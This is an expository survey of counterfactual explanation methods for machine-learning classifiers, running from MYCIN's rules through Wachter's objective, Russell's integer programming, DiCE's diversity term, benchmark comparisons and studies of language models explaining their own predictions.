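Computer scientists were working on explanation long before they used neural networks to decide on loans. MYCIN, developed at Stanford in the 1970s, advised doctors on bacterial infections using several hundred rules written with experts' help. Under one rule, being round and gram-negative (a result of a standard staining test) is strong evidence, with a weight of 0.8, that an organism is *Neisseria*. In *Methods for Generating Explanations*, Scott, Clancey and colleagues argued that both experts and other users would be more likely to accept such a program if it could explain its actions.

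MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging tool. According to *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research*, Edward Shortliffe had added a command that displayed the LISP code for the rule MYCIN was working on whenever it asked the doctor a question. At their weekly meetings, the researchers realised that an English version would partly justify the question to a doctor, so they wrote a program to translate the rules.

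An expert system can show how it reached a conclusion by citing a rule, but every user gets the same rule, whatever they already know. *Customized Explanations Using Causal Knowledge*, which first appeared in 1982, describes a prototype that adapted its explanations to different users. Miller made a similar demand of machine learning in a survey 35 years later.

A system of rules can also answer "why not?" *Explanation*, a page of teaching material from the University of Texas at Austin, describes how this works in EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN for building expert systems in other fields. The program finds the rules that could have led to the missing conclusion and reports the first condition that failed in each. Suppose a bank's rule is to lend to anyone with an income of at least 40 and no missed payments, and it refuses an applicant with an income of 30 and one missed payment. If asked why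 it didn't approve the loan, the program would report only the low income. That answer is correct, but if the applicant then raised their income, they would still be refused because of the missed payment.

Wachter and colleagues consider the rules of early AI closely related to counterfactuals. In one of their examples, a program recommends a tax cut because its two conditions for one are met, high inflation and a trade deficit. They rewrite this as two counterfactual statements. If inflation had been lower, the program would not have recommended a tax cut, and it also would not have recommended one if there had been no trade deficit.

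The rewriting works only if no other rule would have recommended a tax cut anyway. They acknowledge this problem for MYCIN's *Neisseria* rule. The related counterfactual is that the program would not have been confident about *Neisseria* if the organism had not been gram-negative or had not been round. But this counterfactual is not equivalent to the rule, because MYCIN could still identify some organisms without those features as *Neisseria*. Finding out what would have happened requires running the whole program on the changed case.

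Running the whole program also works for decisions that involve several steps. MYCIN's rule takes the result of the staining test as an input. If a modern system inferred that result from a microscope image, its counterfactual could show how the image would have to differ for the decision to change.

### Contrastive and counterfactual explanations

Researchers often use "contrastive explanation" and "counterfactual explanation" interchangeably. In *Efficient Search for Diverse Coherent Explanations*, Russell (2019) groups "contrastive or counterfactual explanations" together as methods that look for a minimal change that alters the output. Mittelstadt and colleagues give "How could I alter the data to get outcome X?" as an example of a search for contrastive explanations. Russell also notes that Brian Lim and Anind Dey called counterfactual explanations "why-not explanations" in 2009.

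Miller distinguishes imagining that a cause had not happened, which is how we test for causation, from imagining a foil, which is a different outcome. *Generating Context-Aware Contrastive Explanations in Rule-based Systems* (2024) makes a similar distinction between explaining why the fact happened and the foil did not, and explaining which past events would have brought the foil about.

Contrastive and counterfactual explanations sometimes coincide. In Miller's table, a fly and a beetle differ only in the number of eyes. "It has five eyes, not two" explains why the program chose "fly" rather than "beetle", and changing five to two would also have changed the label. A spider differs from a beetle in its number of legs, its number of eyes, and its lack of compound eyes and wings. "It has eight legs" is a reasonable answer to "why a spider rather than a beetle?", but changing only the number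 of legs to six would give an eight-eyed, wingless animal that matches nothing in the table. If the program requires a complete match, a counterfactual explanation has to change all four features.

A correct counterfactual can also fail to answer a contrastive question. "With an income of 50 you would have got the loan" is true of our applicant, but it doesn't explain why the bank lent to Asha, whose income is also 30, and not to the applicant. The contrastive answer is that the applicant has savings of 5 and Asha has 20. This answer cites facts already on file, but it doesn't propose a change or show that savings of 15 would have been enough.

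Treating the two as the same is mostly harmless for a bank that can only approve or refuse, provided the applicant's foil is simply an approval. It causes more trouble when there are several possible outcomes or when the questioner is thinking of another person. A search for the nearest input with any different label might turn a bee into a fly when the user wanted to know about beetles. Setting "beetle" as the target would fix that, but the program also needs Asha's data to answer a question about her.

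## Finding the nearest counterfactual for a classifier

With only two features, we can draw the bank's decision boundary and look for the nearest point on it. A web-page filter may use tens of thousands of words as features, so a program has to search for us. In *Explaining Data-Driven Document Classifications*, Martens and Provost made the search manageable by considering only changes that remove words from the page.

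### Removing words until the label changes

Martens and Provost define an explanation as a set of words whose removal changes a web page's label. The set must be minimal, so removing only some of its words would not change the label. For example, removing "welcome", "fiction", "erotic", "enter", "bdsm" and "adult" from one page stops the classifier from labeling it as adult content. "Welcome" and "enter" can signal adult content because many adult sites open with a page that welcomes visitors and asks them to confirm their age.

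Checking every combination would take far too long, since a page with 100 different words has more than 75 million sets of five. The algorithm instead builds up a set one word at a time:

1. Remove each word on its own and run the classifier. Any word that changes the label is an explanation.
2. Take the set that has lowered the score the most without changing the label, and try adding each of the page's other words to it.
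3. Record the sets that change the label, and ignore any larger set that contains one of them.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 up to 30 times.

For a linear classifier, the first explanation the algorithm finds is as short as possible. Each word contributes a fixed amount to the score and the algorithm removes the largest contributions first, so no other set of the same size could lower the score further. In a nonlinear classifier, a word's effect depends on the other words, so a shorter explanation may exist. Martens and Provost looked for shorter ones by swapping words in and out. This shortened fewer than 1% of explanations, by one word each, and the extra search took up to two hours per explanation.

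They tested the method on 25,706 web pages with a vocabulary of 73,730 words. With explanations limited to 30 words, it explained 84% of the linear classifier's decisions, using 15 words on average. For a nonlinear classifier the figures were 82% and 11 words, but each explanation took almost three minutes instead of a few seconds. The method tends to fail on pages with so much adult vocabulary that removing 30 words isn't enough. It did better on pages labelled harmless that the linear classifier had flagged as adult, where it needed nine words on average. Some of those labels turned out to be wrong. One explanation listed "porn" and "hardcore", which suggested that the person who labelled the page had made the mistake.

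Removing words works well for a filter that treats a page as harmless unless it finds evidence to the contrary. But as Wachter and colleagues point out, the method is hard to extend to adding words or changing a quantity such as income.

### Wachter's objective

Wachter and colleagues reused the mathematics that trains neural networks. Training keeps the examples fixed and adjusts the network's weights until its outputs match the right answers. To find a counterfactual, they keep the weights fixed and adjust the input until the output matches the answer they want. They look for the input x′ that solves

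min over x′, max over λ: λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

Here x is the factual, f(x′) is the model's score for the candidate x′, y′ is the target score, and d measures distance. The first term penalises the candidate for missing the target, and the second for its distance from the factual. Taking the maximum over λ rules out any candidate that misses the target, even slightly, because increasing λ raises its total without limit. For candidates that hit the target, the first term is zero, so the closest one has the lowest total.

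A computer has to approach this gradually:

1. Start with random values for x′ and a small λ.
2. Calculate how the total would change if each feature moved a little, and take a small step in the direction that lowers it. Continue until the total stops falling.
3. If the score is still too far from the target, increase λ and go back to step 2.
4. Repeat the whole search from other starting points and keep the best result, because a search can get stuck at a point that is only better than its immediate neighbours.

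For step 2, Wachter and colleagues used Adam, a standard program for training networks, but they found that the choice made little difference.

### Choosing a distance

Our applicant, with an income of 30 and savings of 5, has to raise their score from −2 to 0. To find the smallest change that does this, we have to compare a pound of income with a pound of savings. A common solution is to divide the size of each change by the feature's median absolute deviation. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) credits this to Wachter and colleagues. To calculate the deviation, we find the feature's median value among the bank's customers, measure how far each customer is from it, and take the median of those distances. Adding up the divided changes gives a weighted L1 distance.

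Suppose the median absolute deviation is 10 for income and 4 for savings. Raising income to 50 then gives a distance of 20/10 = 2, and raising savings to 15 gives 10/4 = 2.5. The nearest counterfactual is therefore an income of 50, even though raising savings to 15 is the smaller change in pounds.

With λ = 1, the lowest total is at an income of 45, which the bank would still refuse. With λ = 10 it is at 49.5, and with λ = 100 at 49.95. The income gets closer to 50 without reaching it, because the penalty for a tiny miss is less than the distance saved by stopping short. A programmer who wants a valid counterfactual therefore has to aim for a score slightly above 0.

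Euclidean distance gives a different nearest point, with an income of about 42.2 and savings of about 8.9, at a distance of 1.56. It squares the scaled changes, adds them and takes the square root, so one large change produces a greater distance than two moderate changes with the same total. The L1 distance grows at a constant rate as a feature changes, so its nearest point changes only the feature that raises the score most per unit of distance. The resulting explanation is usually shorter because it mentions only one feature.

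The weights also make the nearest counterfactual depend on other customers. If savings varied more, with a median absolute deviation of 5, the two single changes would be equally near, and with 6 the change in savings would be nearer. SHAP weights depend on other customers too, but here the dependence does less harm, because either change would get the applicant the loan.

### An impossible value for race

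In the first version of their paper, from November 2017, Wachter and colleagues tried several distances on their law-school network, which predicts grades from race, entrance exam score and earlier grade-point average. They asked what would have to change for the prediction to be exactly average. The table shows the results for one student whose predicted grade was slightly below average.

| | Race | Exam | Grade-point average |
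|---|---|---|---|
| Real values | 0 | 30.5 | 3.3 |
| Euclidean distance | −0.65 | 30.7 | 3.7 |
| Euclidean, with race fixed at 0 or 1 | 0 | 31.2 | 4.4 |
| Euclidean, with changes divided by standard deviations | 0 | 33.0 | 3.3 |

The data record race as 0 or 1, so −0.65 is meaningless, as is the 2.02 that the search gave for another student. Wachter and colleagues then ran the search twice, with race set to 0 and then to 1, and kept the closer result. This fixed the problem with race but raised the student's grade-point average to 4.4, when most American scales stop at 4. The plain Euclidean distance treats one exam point and one grade point as equal, even though grades vary over a much smaller range. Dividing by the standard deviations corrected this, and the search then changed only the exam score.

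The first search changed race because doing so moved the prediction, so the network uses race even though race doesn't change in the last two rows. A nearest counterfactual gives the smallest change that crosses the decision boundary, and it may leave out other features that affect the prediction.

For their diabetes network, Wachter and colleagues switched to the L1 distance and kept each value within the range of the training data. Two of the three explanations they report change only the insulin level, and the third also changes the glucose level.

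### Adversarial images and plausibility

Computer-vision researchers were already solving almost the same problem to attack classifiers. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image that makes a classifier mislabel it. The DeepFool method searches for the smallest change that alters the label. Wachter and colleagues describe such a change as "a counterfactual by a different name". Techniques for attacking large networks can therefore also produce counterfactuals quickly.

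The similarity is also a problem, because these attacks tend to change many pixels by amounts people can barely see. The result is valid and very close to the original, but it doesn't show what distinguishes a cat from a dog. Wachter and colleagues suggest that such images lie just outside the space of real images. They conclude that a counterfactual must come from a world that is possible as well as close, and that counterfactuals would not be reliable explanations for images until researchers could better describe the space of real images.

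*Counterfactual Training* (Altmeyer, Buszydlik and colleagues, 2026) reports a proposal that adversarial examples are the counterfactuals that the model gets wrong. For example, an altered loan applicant is an adversarial example if the bank's network approves them but they would default. The paper defines a plausible counterfactual as one that very probably belongs among the real cases of the desired class. For a loan, it should resemble people who repaid theirs.

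A search can favour plausible results by penalising candidates that are far from real data. However, this may hide a fault in the model, since the network might still approve absurd applications that the search now avoids. Altmeyer and colleagues change the model instead. During training, they repeatedly run a gradient search for counterfactuals and penalise the network when the results differ from real members of the target class. They also use candidates from partway through the search as adversarial examples, which the network must learn to classify correctly. This made counterfactuals up to 90% less implausible and the models more robust to adversarial examples. The method can't explain a decision that an existing model has already made.

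### The main kinds of search

Researchers have developed many alternatives to Wachter's method. *Recourse Bench* (Ahmed, Khotanlou and colleagues, 2026) compares 27 methods, which differ in the access they need to the model and in what they can guarantee.

Gradient search, which includes Wachter's method, requires the rate at which the model's score changes with each feature. It can handle very large networks, but it may stop at a counterfactual that isn't the nearest, or find none. It also doesn't work directly on a decision tree, because a tree's score is flat between thresholds and jumps at each one.

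Exact methods turn the model into a set of constraints and pass them to a solver. For our applicant, the solver would minimise the weighted distance while requiring a score of at least 0. Russell's 2019 method does this for linear models with integer programming, which can restrict some variables to whole numbers, so race could never be −0.65. Other methods use logic solvers. One of these, CEMSP, tries to change as few features as possible. In a decision tree, each route to an approval is a list of conditions such as "income above 40", so a program can find the list that the applicant could meet with the smallest change. When an exact solver finishes, it has either found the nearest counterfactual or proved that none exists. But the time it needs can grow exponentially with the size of the model. A network of 40 units, each either on or off, has about a trillion possible patterns, and the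 solver has to rule out all but the best.

A method called FACE searches through real cases instead. It links each customer in the data to similar customers and looks for a short path, through well-populated regions, to someone the model approves. Our applicant's path might go from (30, 5) through a customer with (36, 7) to one with (43, 9), who scores 0.1. The end point is a real customer, so its combination of values can occur. But it is further away than necessary, at a weighted distance of 2.3 instead of 2. If the data contain few approved customers like the applicant, there may be no good path.

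Generative methods learn from data what realistic cases look like. An autoencoder is a network that compresses each case into a few numbers and then reconstructs it. A search can vary those numbers until the reconstructed case gets the desired label. *FCx* (Markou, Kalogeraki and Gunopulos, 2026) instead trains the network to produce a counterfactual directly, with penalties for faults including missing the desired label, changing many features, reducing someone's age, and landing where data are sparser than around neighbouring cases. The penalties discourage these faults but don't rule them out, and the results are only as realistic as what the network has learned. Such networks also have trouble reconstructing categorical features, such as type of employment.

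Model-agnostic methods need only the model's outputs. Growing Spheres, for example, tries random points at increasing distances from the factual until one gets a different label. This works for any model, but it can take many queries and doesn't guarantee the nearest counterfactual. Other methods use fewer queries by fitting a simple model around the factual and searching that model instead. Their counterfactuals are valid only if the simple model is accurate near the boundary.

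Queries are especially expensive when the classifier is a language model. In *Algorithmic Recourse of In-Context Learning for Tabular Data*, Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models that classify a new case from labelled examples in the prompt. Their method reduces the number of queries by focusing on a few important features. Changing the examples in the prompt can change both the decision and the nearest counterfactual for the same applicant, so a bank would have to keep the prompt as well as the model to check an explanation later.

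### How the methods compare

Ahmed and colleagues ran each method on up to 50 people who had received an unfavourable prediction. The table shows one method of each kind on a credit dataset with 20 features, where the classifier was a small neural network. Plausibility is the average distance to the five nearest real cases, so lower is better. Time is the total for the whole group.

| Method | Search | Valid | Features changed | Distance from factual | Distance to real cases | Seconds |
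|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wachter | gradient | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 37.7 |
| CEMSP | logic solver | 100% | 2.2 | 0.92 | 0.23 | 1.1 |
| FACE | paths through data | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.2 |
| CFVAE | generative | 100% | 11.9 | 2.00 | 0.04 | 0.7 |
| Growing Spheres | random | 100% | 4.2 | 1.80 | 1.23 | 5.6 |

Wachter's method stayed closest to the factual but failed for three people in ten. The averages cover only the successes, so leaving out the hardest cases may make the method look better than it is. CFVAE produced the most plausible counterfactuals of the five methods, but it changed 12 of the 20 features. CEMSP changed only two features, but by large amounts. Each test included at most 50 people, so small differences between methods mean little.

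The type of classifier often mattered more. When Ahmed and colleagues replaced the network with a linear model, Wachter's method succeeded for everyone and took 0.8 seconds. They describe it as consistently running in under a second, but it took about 40 seconds on the network. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, CFVAE's validity fell from 100% with the linear model to 38% with the network. The validity of LARR, which searches a simple approximation of the classifier, fell from 100% to 0%. A good result on a linear model is therefore weak evidence that a method will work on a network.

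### Properties that cannot hold together

Better algorithms might improve on these trade-offs, but *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* lists nine properties and proves that no method can satisfy any of seven combinations of them for every classifier and every case.

One of these combinations asks a method to do three things:

- give every person an explanation
- mention only values that differ from the person's own
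- make sure that those values change the decision whatever the other features are

Suppose cards and shops can only be British or French, and a fraud filter blocks a payment when the two don't match. It blocks a British card in a French shop. Changing the shop to British would get the payment approved, but only because the card is British. Changing the card to French would also work, but only because the shop is French. Changing both would leave them mismatched. So no set of changes guarantees approval regardless of the values left unchanged.

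Nearly all existing methods drop the third requirement and guarantee a different decision only if everything else stays the same. For example, an income of 50 is enough for our applicant only if their savings are at least 5.

A method also can't always give everyone with the same decision the same non-empty explanation while mentioning only values that each person lacks. If the bank told every refused applicant "with an income of £50,000 you would have got the loan", some of them would already earn £50,000 but have no savings.

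The nine properties don't include proximity, sparsity or plausibility. The theorems therefore don't show that the conflicts between these in the benchmark are unavoidable.

### Asking a language model for its own counterfactual

A language model that classifies cases can also propose its own counterfactuals, without a separate search. To do this correctly, it has to predict how it would classify the altered case. Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, found that models sometimes had trouble producing a counterfactual, and that when they later classified the ones they produced, the result often differed from the one they had intended.

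Mayne and colleagues measured how far language models' counterfactuals for their own predictions were from the nearest ones. They gave seven models three simple tasks, such as predicting from age and education whether someone earns more than $50,000. Each task had fewer than 2,000 possible inputs, so they could get each model's prediction on every one and find the exact decision boundary. They then asked each model to change an input so that its prediction would flip, and asked for its prediction on the altered input in a new conversation.

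When simply asked for a counterfactual, the models gave a valid one 97% of the time on the income task, on average. But across all three tasks, only 2.9% of the counterfactuals made the smallest possible change. OpenAI's o3's counterfactuals were always valid, largely because it made huge changes. When asked how a house would have to differ to be worth more than $1.5 million, it proposed the largest house in the dataset in 46% of cases.

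When the models were asked for the smallest change, average validity on the income task fell to 36%, because the changes they proposed were usually too small to cross the decision boundary. An applicant who followed such an explanation would often get the same decision. Across all tasks, the models found the exact minimum 14.9% of the time, and no model exceeded 32% on any task.

The researchers also checked whether the models' decision boundaries were too unstable for any answer to be reliably right. They reworded the income question 50 times for Llama 3.3 70B, and 91.4% of its invalid counterfactuals failed under every wording, which suggests that instability doesn't explain most of its failures. Among the seven models tested, the more capable ones were not clearly better at the task, and reasoning before answering didn't seem to help. All seven date from 2024 or 2025, and newer models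 may do better.

In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026) got much higher validity with text. They asked ten models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families to make minimal edits that would flip their own answers about film reviews and about whether one sentence follows from another. With the basic prompt, the smallest models succeeded between 3% and 53% of the time, depending on the family and task, and the largest between 82% and 94%. Each doubling in size added about 12 percentage points.

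The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model can change its classification of a film review by replacing "dull" with "engaging", but that edit may take the text well past the decision boundary. Kalyvas and colleagues measured how much of the original text survived, but there are far too many possible texts to find the smallest edit that changes the classification. Their results therefore show that large models can cross the boundary with fairly small edits, but not that the models can locate it.

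They also asked the models to name the decisive words first and then change only those. The edits usually became smaller and overlapped more with the words people had marked as important, but overall they flipped the answer less often. An explanation can therefore look more sensible to a reader while being less accurate about the model.

Repeated attempts at an edit work better than a single one. *iFlip* (2026) has a language model revise its edit using feedback on the classifier's confidence and the words that most influenced the classifier, and stops once the result is good enough. This gave a better balance between validity and small edits than three earlier methods. As in other model-agnostic searches, the language model only suggests changes, and the classifier's output shows whether they work.

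## Why several different counterfactuals are offered and how they are found

Telling a refused applicant that an income of £50,000 would have been enough is not much help if they have no way to earn more. Our applicant, with an income of £30,000 and savings of £5,000, would also have got the loan with savings of £15,000, but a search for the nearest counterfactual returns only the change in income. Wachter and colleagues pointed out that a single counterfactual may rest on data that are correct and that the person can't change, even though changing other data would have led to a better decision. They suggested offering several diverse counterfactuals, where diversity is how much the counterfactuals in a set differ from one another. Russell adds that it is also useful for the applicant to know if no other counterfactual exists.

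A single counterfactual can also hide another ground for the decision, such as savings or, more seriously, the applicant's race.

Laugel, Jeyasothy and colleagues (2023), in *Achieving Diversity in Counterfactual Explanations*, add that programmers don't know in advance what a user wants from an explanation. The researchers took one case from each of two datasets and looked for counterfactuals that were close to it and also lay among many real cases. These two aims conflict, and the counterfactuals were in quite different parts of the data depending on how the program combined the aims. Programmers rarely justify how they combine them, so Laugel and colleagues would rather show people several counterfactuals and let them choose.

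One decision can have many counterfactual explanations. Critics call this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. They object that people prefer simple explanations, and that the number of counterfactuals can grow exponentially with the number of features. Fernández-Loría and colleagues reply that a program can rank the counterfactuals by how relevant they are to the user. This still requires a way to find a set worth ranking.

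### Forbidding changes already used

Wachter and colleagues suggested that local optima, the points where a search can get stuck, might supply the diversity. A program would run the search from several random starting points and keep the different results. This can't work for a linear classifier, because both parts of Wachter's objective, the squared miss and the weighted distance, are then convex (roughly, bowl-shaped), and so is their sum. The sum therefore has a single minimum, apart from ties, and our applicant ends up with an income of about 50 wherever the search starts.

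Russell's 2019 method for linear classifiers instead forbids changes that earlier counterfactuals have used. It also handles features that mix numbers with codes, which occur in real credit data. In a dataset from the credit-scoring company FICO, "months since most recent delinquency" usually holds a number of months. But −7 can mean that the person has never missed a payment, −8 that there are no usable records, and −9 that there is no credit-bureau record. A difference of 1 between two of these codes therefore doesn't mean a difference of one month.

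Russell replaces each such feature with a number and a row of on/off switches, one for each code and one for "ordinary number". An unconstrained search could turn on two codes at once, which would describe no possible applicant. Russell therefore requires exactly one switch to be on, and lets the number differ from its default only when the "ordinary number" switch is on. An integer-programming solver then finds the smallest weighted change that produces the desired decision within these constraints. The usual weights divide by the median absolute deviation, which is zero for an on/off switch, so Russell uses a rescaled standard deviation for the switches.

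To produce a set, the method repeats the search with more and more restrictions:

1. Find the nearest counterfactual.
2. Forbid the changes it made. If it changed one number to another, that number must now keep its original value, but the feature may still switch to a code. If it switched to a code, the solver may not use that code again but may use others.
3. Solve the problem again. If a new restriction leaves no solution, remove it.
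4. Stop when the solver returns the same counterfactual twice in a row.

For our applicant, the method first finds an income of 50. It then forbids changes to income and finds savings of 15. Forbidding changes to savings as well would leave no solution, so the method lifts the restriction on savings, finds savings of 15 again and stops. The applicant gets two options that change different features.

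Russell tested the method on the same five law students for whom Wachter and colleagues had reported explanations, using a linear model instead of their neural network. Wachter's single counterfactuals had mentioned race only for the two black students, while Russell's sets of counterfactuals also mentioned it for two of the other three. One of these non-black students had an entrance exam score of 48, the highest in the group, and a predicted grade above average. The nearest counterfactual lowered the exam score to 32.3, but the next one changed only the student's race to black, which was enough to bring the predicted grade below average.

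Only 6% of the people in the data identified as black, so the weighted distance treats a change of race as very large. Russell points out that with a slightly weaker bias, the nearest counterfactual might always have changed the exam score, and nobody would have seen the bias. The two students whose sets of counterfactuals revealed it had good predictions, however. People rarely ask for explanations of good predictions, so an auditor is more likely than an applicant to find this kind of evidence.

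For one person with a "bad" credit score in the FICO data, Russell's method produced eight counterfactuals. In order of distance, they changed 3, 3, 3, 3, 1, 6, 8 and 13 features. The counterfactual with a single change would be the easiest to read, but it requires the average age of the person's accounts to be 352 months instead of 37, so the person would have to wait decades.

The later counterfactuals also became more alike. Once a group of large changes brings a case almost to the decision boundary, the solver may keep those changes and just switch minor features on and off. Russell recommends cutting the list short before showing it to anyone, and suggests that a less greedy search would give more variety.

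### Rewarding differences

Mothilal, Sharma and Tan (2020), in *Explaining Machine Learning Classifiers through Diverse Counterfactual Explanations*, introduced DiCE, the program that Smith later tested against Pearl's method. DiCE searches for all the counterfactuals at once and works for any model whose score changes smoothly with its inputs, including neural networks. For a factual x and a set of k counterfactuals c₁ to c_k, it minimises

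(1/k) Σ yloss(f(cᵢ), y) + (λ₁/k) Σ dist(cᵢ, x) − λ₂ det(K)

The first term penalises counterfactuals that don't get the desired outcome y. Wachter's objective penalises any distance from a target score, but DiCE's penalty falls to zero once the model's probability for y reaches about 0.73. Aiming for a probability of 1 would push the counterfactuals much further from the factual than necessary.

The second term is the average distance between the counterfactuals and the factual. For numerical features, DiCE divides each change by the feature's median absolute deviation and averages the results. For categorical features, such as type of job, any change counts as 1, because how common a category is is a poor guide to how hard it is to enter.

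The third term rewards diversity. K is a table with a row and a column for each counterfactual, and its entries measure how similar they are:

K_ij = 1/(1 + dist(cᵢ, cⱼ))

Two identical counterfactuals have a similarity of 1, and the similarity falls towards 0 as they move apart. The determinant of the similarity matrix, det(K), combines all the similarities into one number. For three counterfactuals with pairwise similarities a, b and c, it is 1 + 2abc − a² − b² − c². The table shows three cases.

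| Distances between the counterfactuals | Similarities | Average distance | Determinant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.1, 1, 1 | 0.91, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.13 |
| 0, 1.5, 1.5 | 1, 0.4, 0.4 | 1 | 0 |

If we move two of the counterfactuals so that they are 0.1 apart, the average distance drops by less than a third, but the determinant drops by about three quarters. In the last row, two counterfactuals are identical and the third is far away, so the average distance is as high as in the first row but the determinant is zero. The determinant therefore penalises near-duplicates even when the average distance is high. It also never exceeds 1, so DiCE gains little by moving counterfactuals apart once they are very different.

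DiCE starts from random values and adjusts the whole set in up to 5,000 small steps. Mothilal and colleagues set λ₁ to 0.5 and λ₂ to 1 after trying several values. The formula has no term for sparsity, so an optional final step returns slightly changed numerical features to their original values as long as the decision stays favourable.

### How well DiCE worked

Mothilal and colleagues tested DiCE on 500 cases from each of four datasets, covering income, bail decisions and two kinds of credit. They requested up to ten counterfactuals per case for the predictions of small neural networks, and compared DiCE with random restarts and with a version that had no diversity term. Nearly 100% of DiCE's counterfactuals were valid and unique, however many were requested. The other two methods did worse as the number rose. On the bail data, which has only five features, neither could find more than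 six counterfactuals for any case.

DiCE's sets were also more diverse. The largest difference was on data from the lender Lending Club, where the numerical features in its sets of ten differed by up to eleven times as much as in the other methods' sets. This measure is an average distance between pairs, which DiCE doesn't directly optimise, since it optimises the determinant. But its counterfactuals were further from the factual. Mothilal and colleagues accept that no method can maximise both diversity and proximity, and think the right balance depends on the application.

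For linear models, DiCE found a larger number of valid counterfactuals than Russell's method, and they were more diverse. On two datasets, they were also closer to the factual and changed fewer features. DiCE found more valid counterfactuals partly because it keeps going until it has the number requested, whereas Russell's method stops when it runs out of new changes.

Some of the results exposed bias, as Russell's had. The model predicted that an African-American woman over 45 with ten earlier offences would reoffend, and one of her counterfactuals changed only her race, to Caucasian. Other results would be useless as advice. A 22-year-old woman with a high-school education and a predicted income below $50,000 received a counterfactual in which she was a married man of 65 with a master's degree. Mothilal and colleagues expect users or experts to specify which features the program may not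 change.

They also wanted to know whether a set would help someone guess how the model treats similar cases. Instead of asking people, they used a simple program that gives each new case the outcome of the nearest example it has seen, where the examples are the factual and its counterfactuals. They then tested it on random cases near the factual. On the income data, with four counterfactuals, the stand-in had an F1 score of 0.44 at predicting the desired outcome, compared with 0.19 for LIME. (F1 runs from 0 to 1 and falls when a program misses cases or raises false alarms.)

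This is weak evidence for diversity. The stand-in usually did about as well with counterfactuals from random restarts, and two counterfactuals seemed to be nearly enough. The stand-in also makes predictions in a way that people probably don't. Given our applicant and the counterfactual with an income of 50, it would predict approval for anyone with the same savings and an income above 40, because that income is closer to 50 than to 30. A person who hears that 50 would have been enough is more likely to take 50 as the threshold.

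### Different features, values and directions

Two counterfactuals can be far apart without offering a real choice. Suppose we use DiCE's formula with the median absolute deviations from earlier, 10 for income and 4 for savings. The pair "income of 50" and "savings of 15" has a determinant of 0.91. The pair "income of 50" and "income of 90" has a determinant of 0.89, although both of its counterfactuals involve earning more. DiCE's distance term would penalize an income of 90, but its diversity term scores the two pairs almost equally.

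Laugel and colleagues distinguish diversity in feature values from diversity in actions. Of the 33 methods they list, 24 aim for different values, including DiCE, and only six aim for different actions, including Russell's. They argue that people benefit from differences they can see and use, such as a choice between earning more and saving more, while different values of the same features mostly help developers who want to map the decision boundary. They say this argument still needs to be tested with people.

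Actions can also differ in direction. If a rule approves low and high values of a feature but rejects those in the middle, one counterfactual could increase the feature and another could decrease it. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) applies a similar idea to images, using a search that may move only in directions earlier counterfactuals haven't used. Its experiments produced only one or two counterfactuals per image, because few distinct ones exist.

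A few methods offer several counterfactuals, each with a different compromise between the criteria for a good explanation. Our applicant could choose between changing only savings, to 15, and making smaller changes to both features, to an income of 36 and savings of 12. Laugel and colleagues think offering this choice works for sparsity, which anyone can see, but not for closeness to real data. An applicant can't tell which counterfactual resembles more of the bank's customers.

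### Sets that stay the same

Diversity may also make explanations more stable. Our applicant's nearest counterfactual can switch from income to savings when the bank's data on other customers change. A list with both options would change only in order. In 2024, Francesco Leofante and Nico Potyka proposed using diversity in this way to make counterfactuals more robust.

If a rule rejects applicants in the middle of a range, similar applicants on either side of the midpoint get opposite advice when each receives only one counterfactual. If both receive one option in each direction, their explanations are almost the same. In practice, Russell found that two people with very similar credit records received similar lists of counterfactuals.

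Ahmed and colleagues compared four methods that produce sets of counterfactuals, including Leofante and Potyka's, which they call Diverse Dist. They asked for up to five per person on a German credit dataset. The table shows the results for a small neural network.

| Method | Search | Valid | Distance between counterfactuals | Distance from factual | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiCE | gradient | 100% | 1.07 | 1.10 | 438.0 |
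| COLS | heuristic | 98% | 0.88 | 0.80 | 118.8 |
| CEMSP | logic solver | 74% | 0.92 | 0.93 | 7.4 |
| Diverse Dist. | real cases | 100% | 0.26 | 0.23 | 1.2 |

Diverse Dist. was by far the fastest method and produced counterfactuals much closer to the factual than the others did, but its counterfactuals were the most alike. DiCE's counterfactuals differed most from each other and took more than seven minutes to generate. With a linear model, COLS produced counterfactuals that were more diverse than DiCE's and closer to the factual.

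Counterfactuals may also need to be robust to changes in the model. If the bank retrains its classifier before the applicant reapplies, one of several options may still work even if the others fail. Ahmed and colleagues measured how well counterfactuals survive such a change, but they didn't test any of these four methods, so their benchmark doesn't show whether diversity helps.

### Methods from 2025 and 2026

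*GradCFA* (2026), which combines counterfactuals with feature attribution, uses DiCE's determinant as the diversity term in its objective. *DCFO* (2025), which explains why a program has flagged a case as an outlier, gets diversity by dividing the possible inputs into regions. It keeps at most one counterfactual from each region, the closest it finds. This avoids balancing diversity against proximity in a single formula, but two counterfactuals on either side of a border between regions could still be close together.

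*Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (2026) describes running several methods on the same case to get varied counterfactuals. The program keeps those on the Pareto front, meaning those that no other candidate beats on one criterion without doing worse on another. It then chooses one of them without using the user's preferences. This spares the user a long list but gives up the main advantage of a diverse set, which is that users can choose a change they are able to make. The program might choose a counterfactual that requires a higher income for an applicant who can't earn more.

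### Do more options help people?

Mothilal and colleagues left open whether the effort of choosing from a larger set of counterfactuals might outweigh its benefits. Bove, Lesot and colleagues (2023), in *Investigating the Intelligibility of Plural Counterfactual Examples for Non-Expert Users*, worried that several counterfactuals could confuse people who know little about machine learning or the subject of the decision. They designed an interface to help users compare the options and tested it with people. According to Laugel and colleagues, whose review shares two authors with that study, showing several explanations improved participants' understanding and satisfaction.

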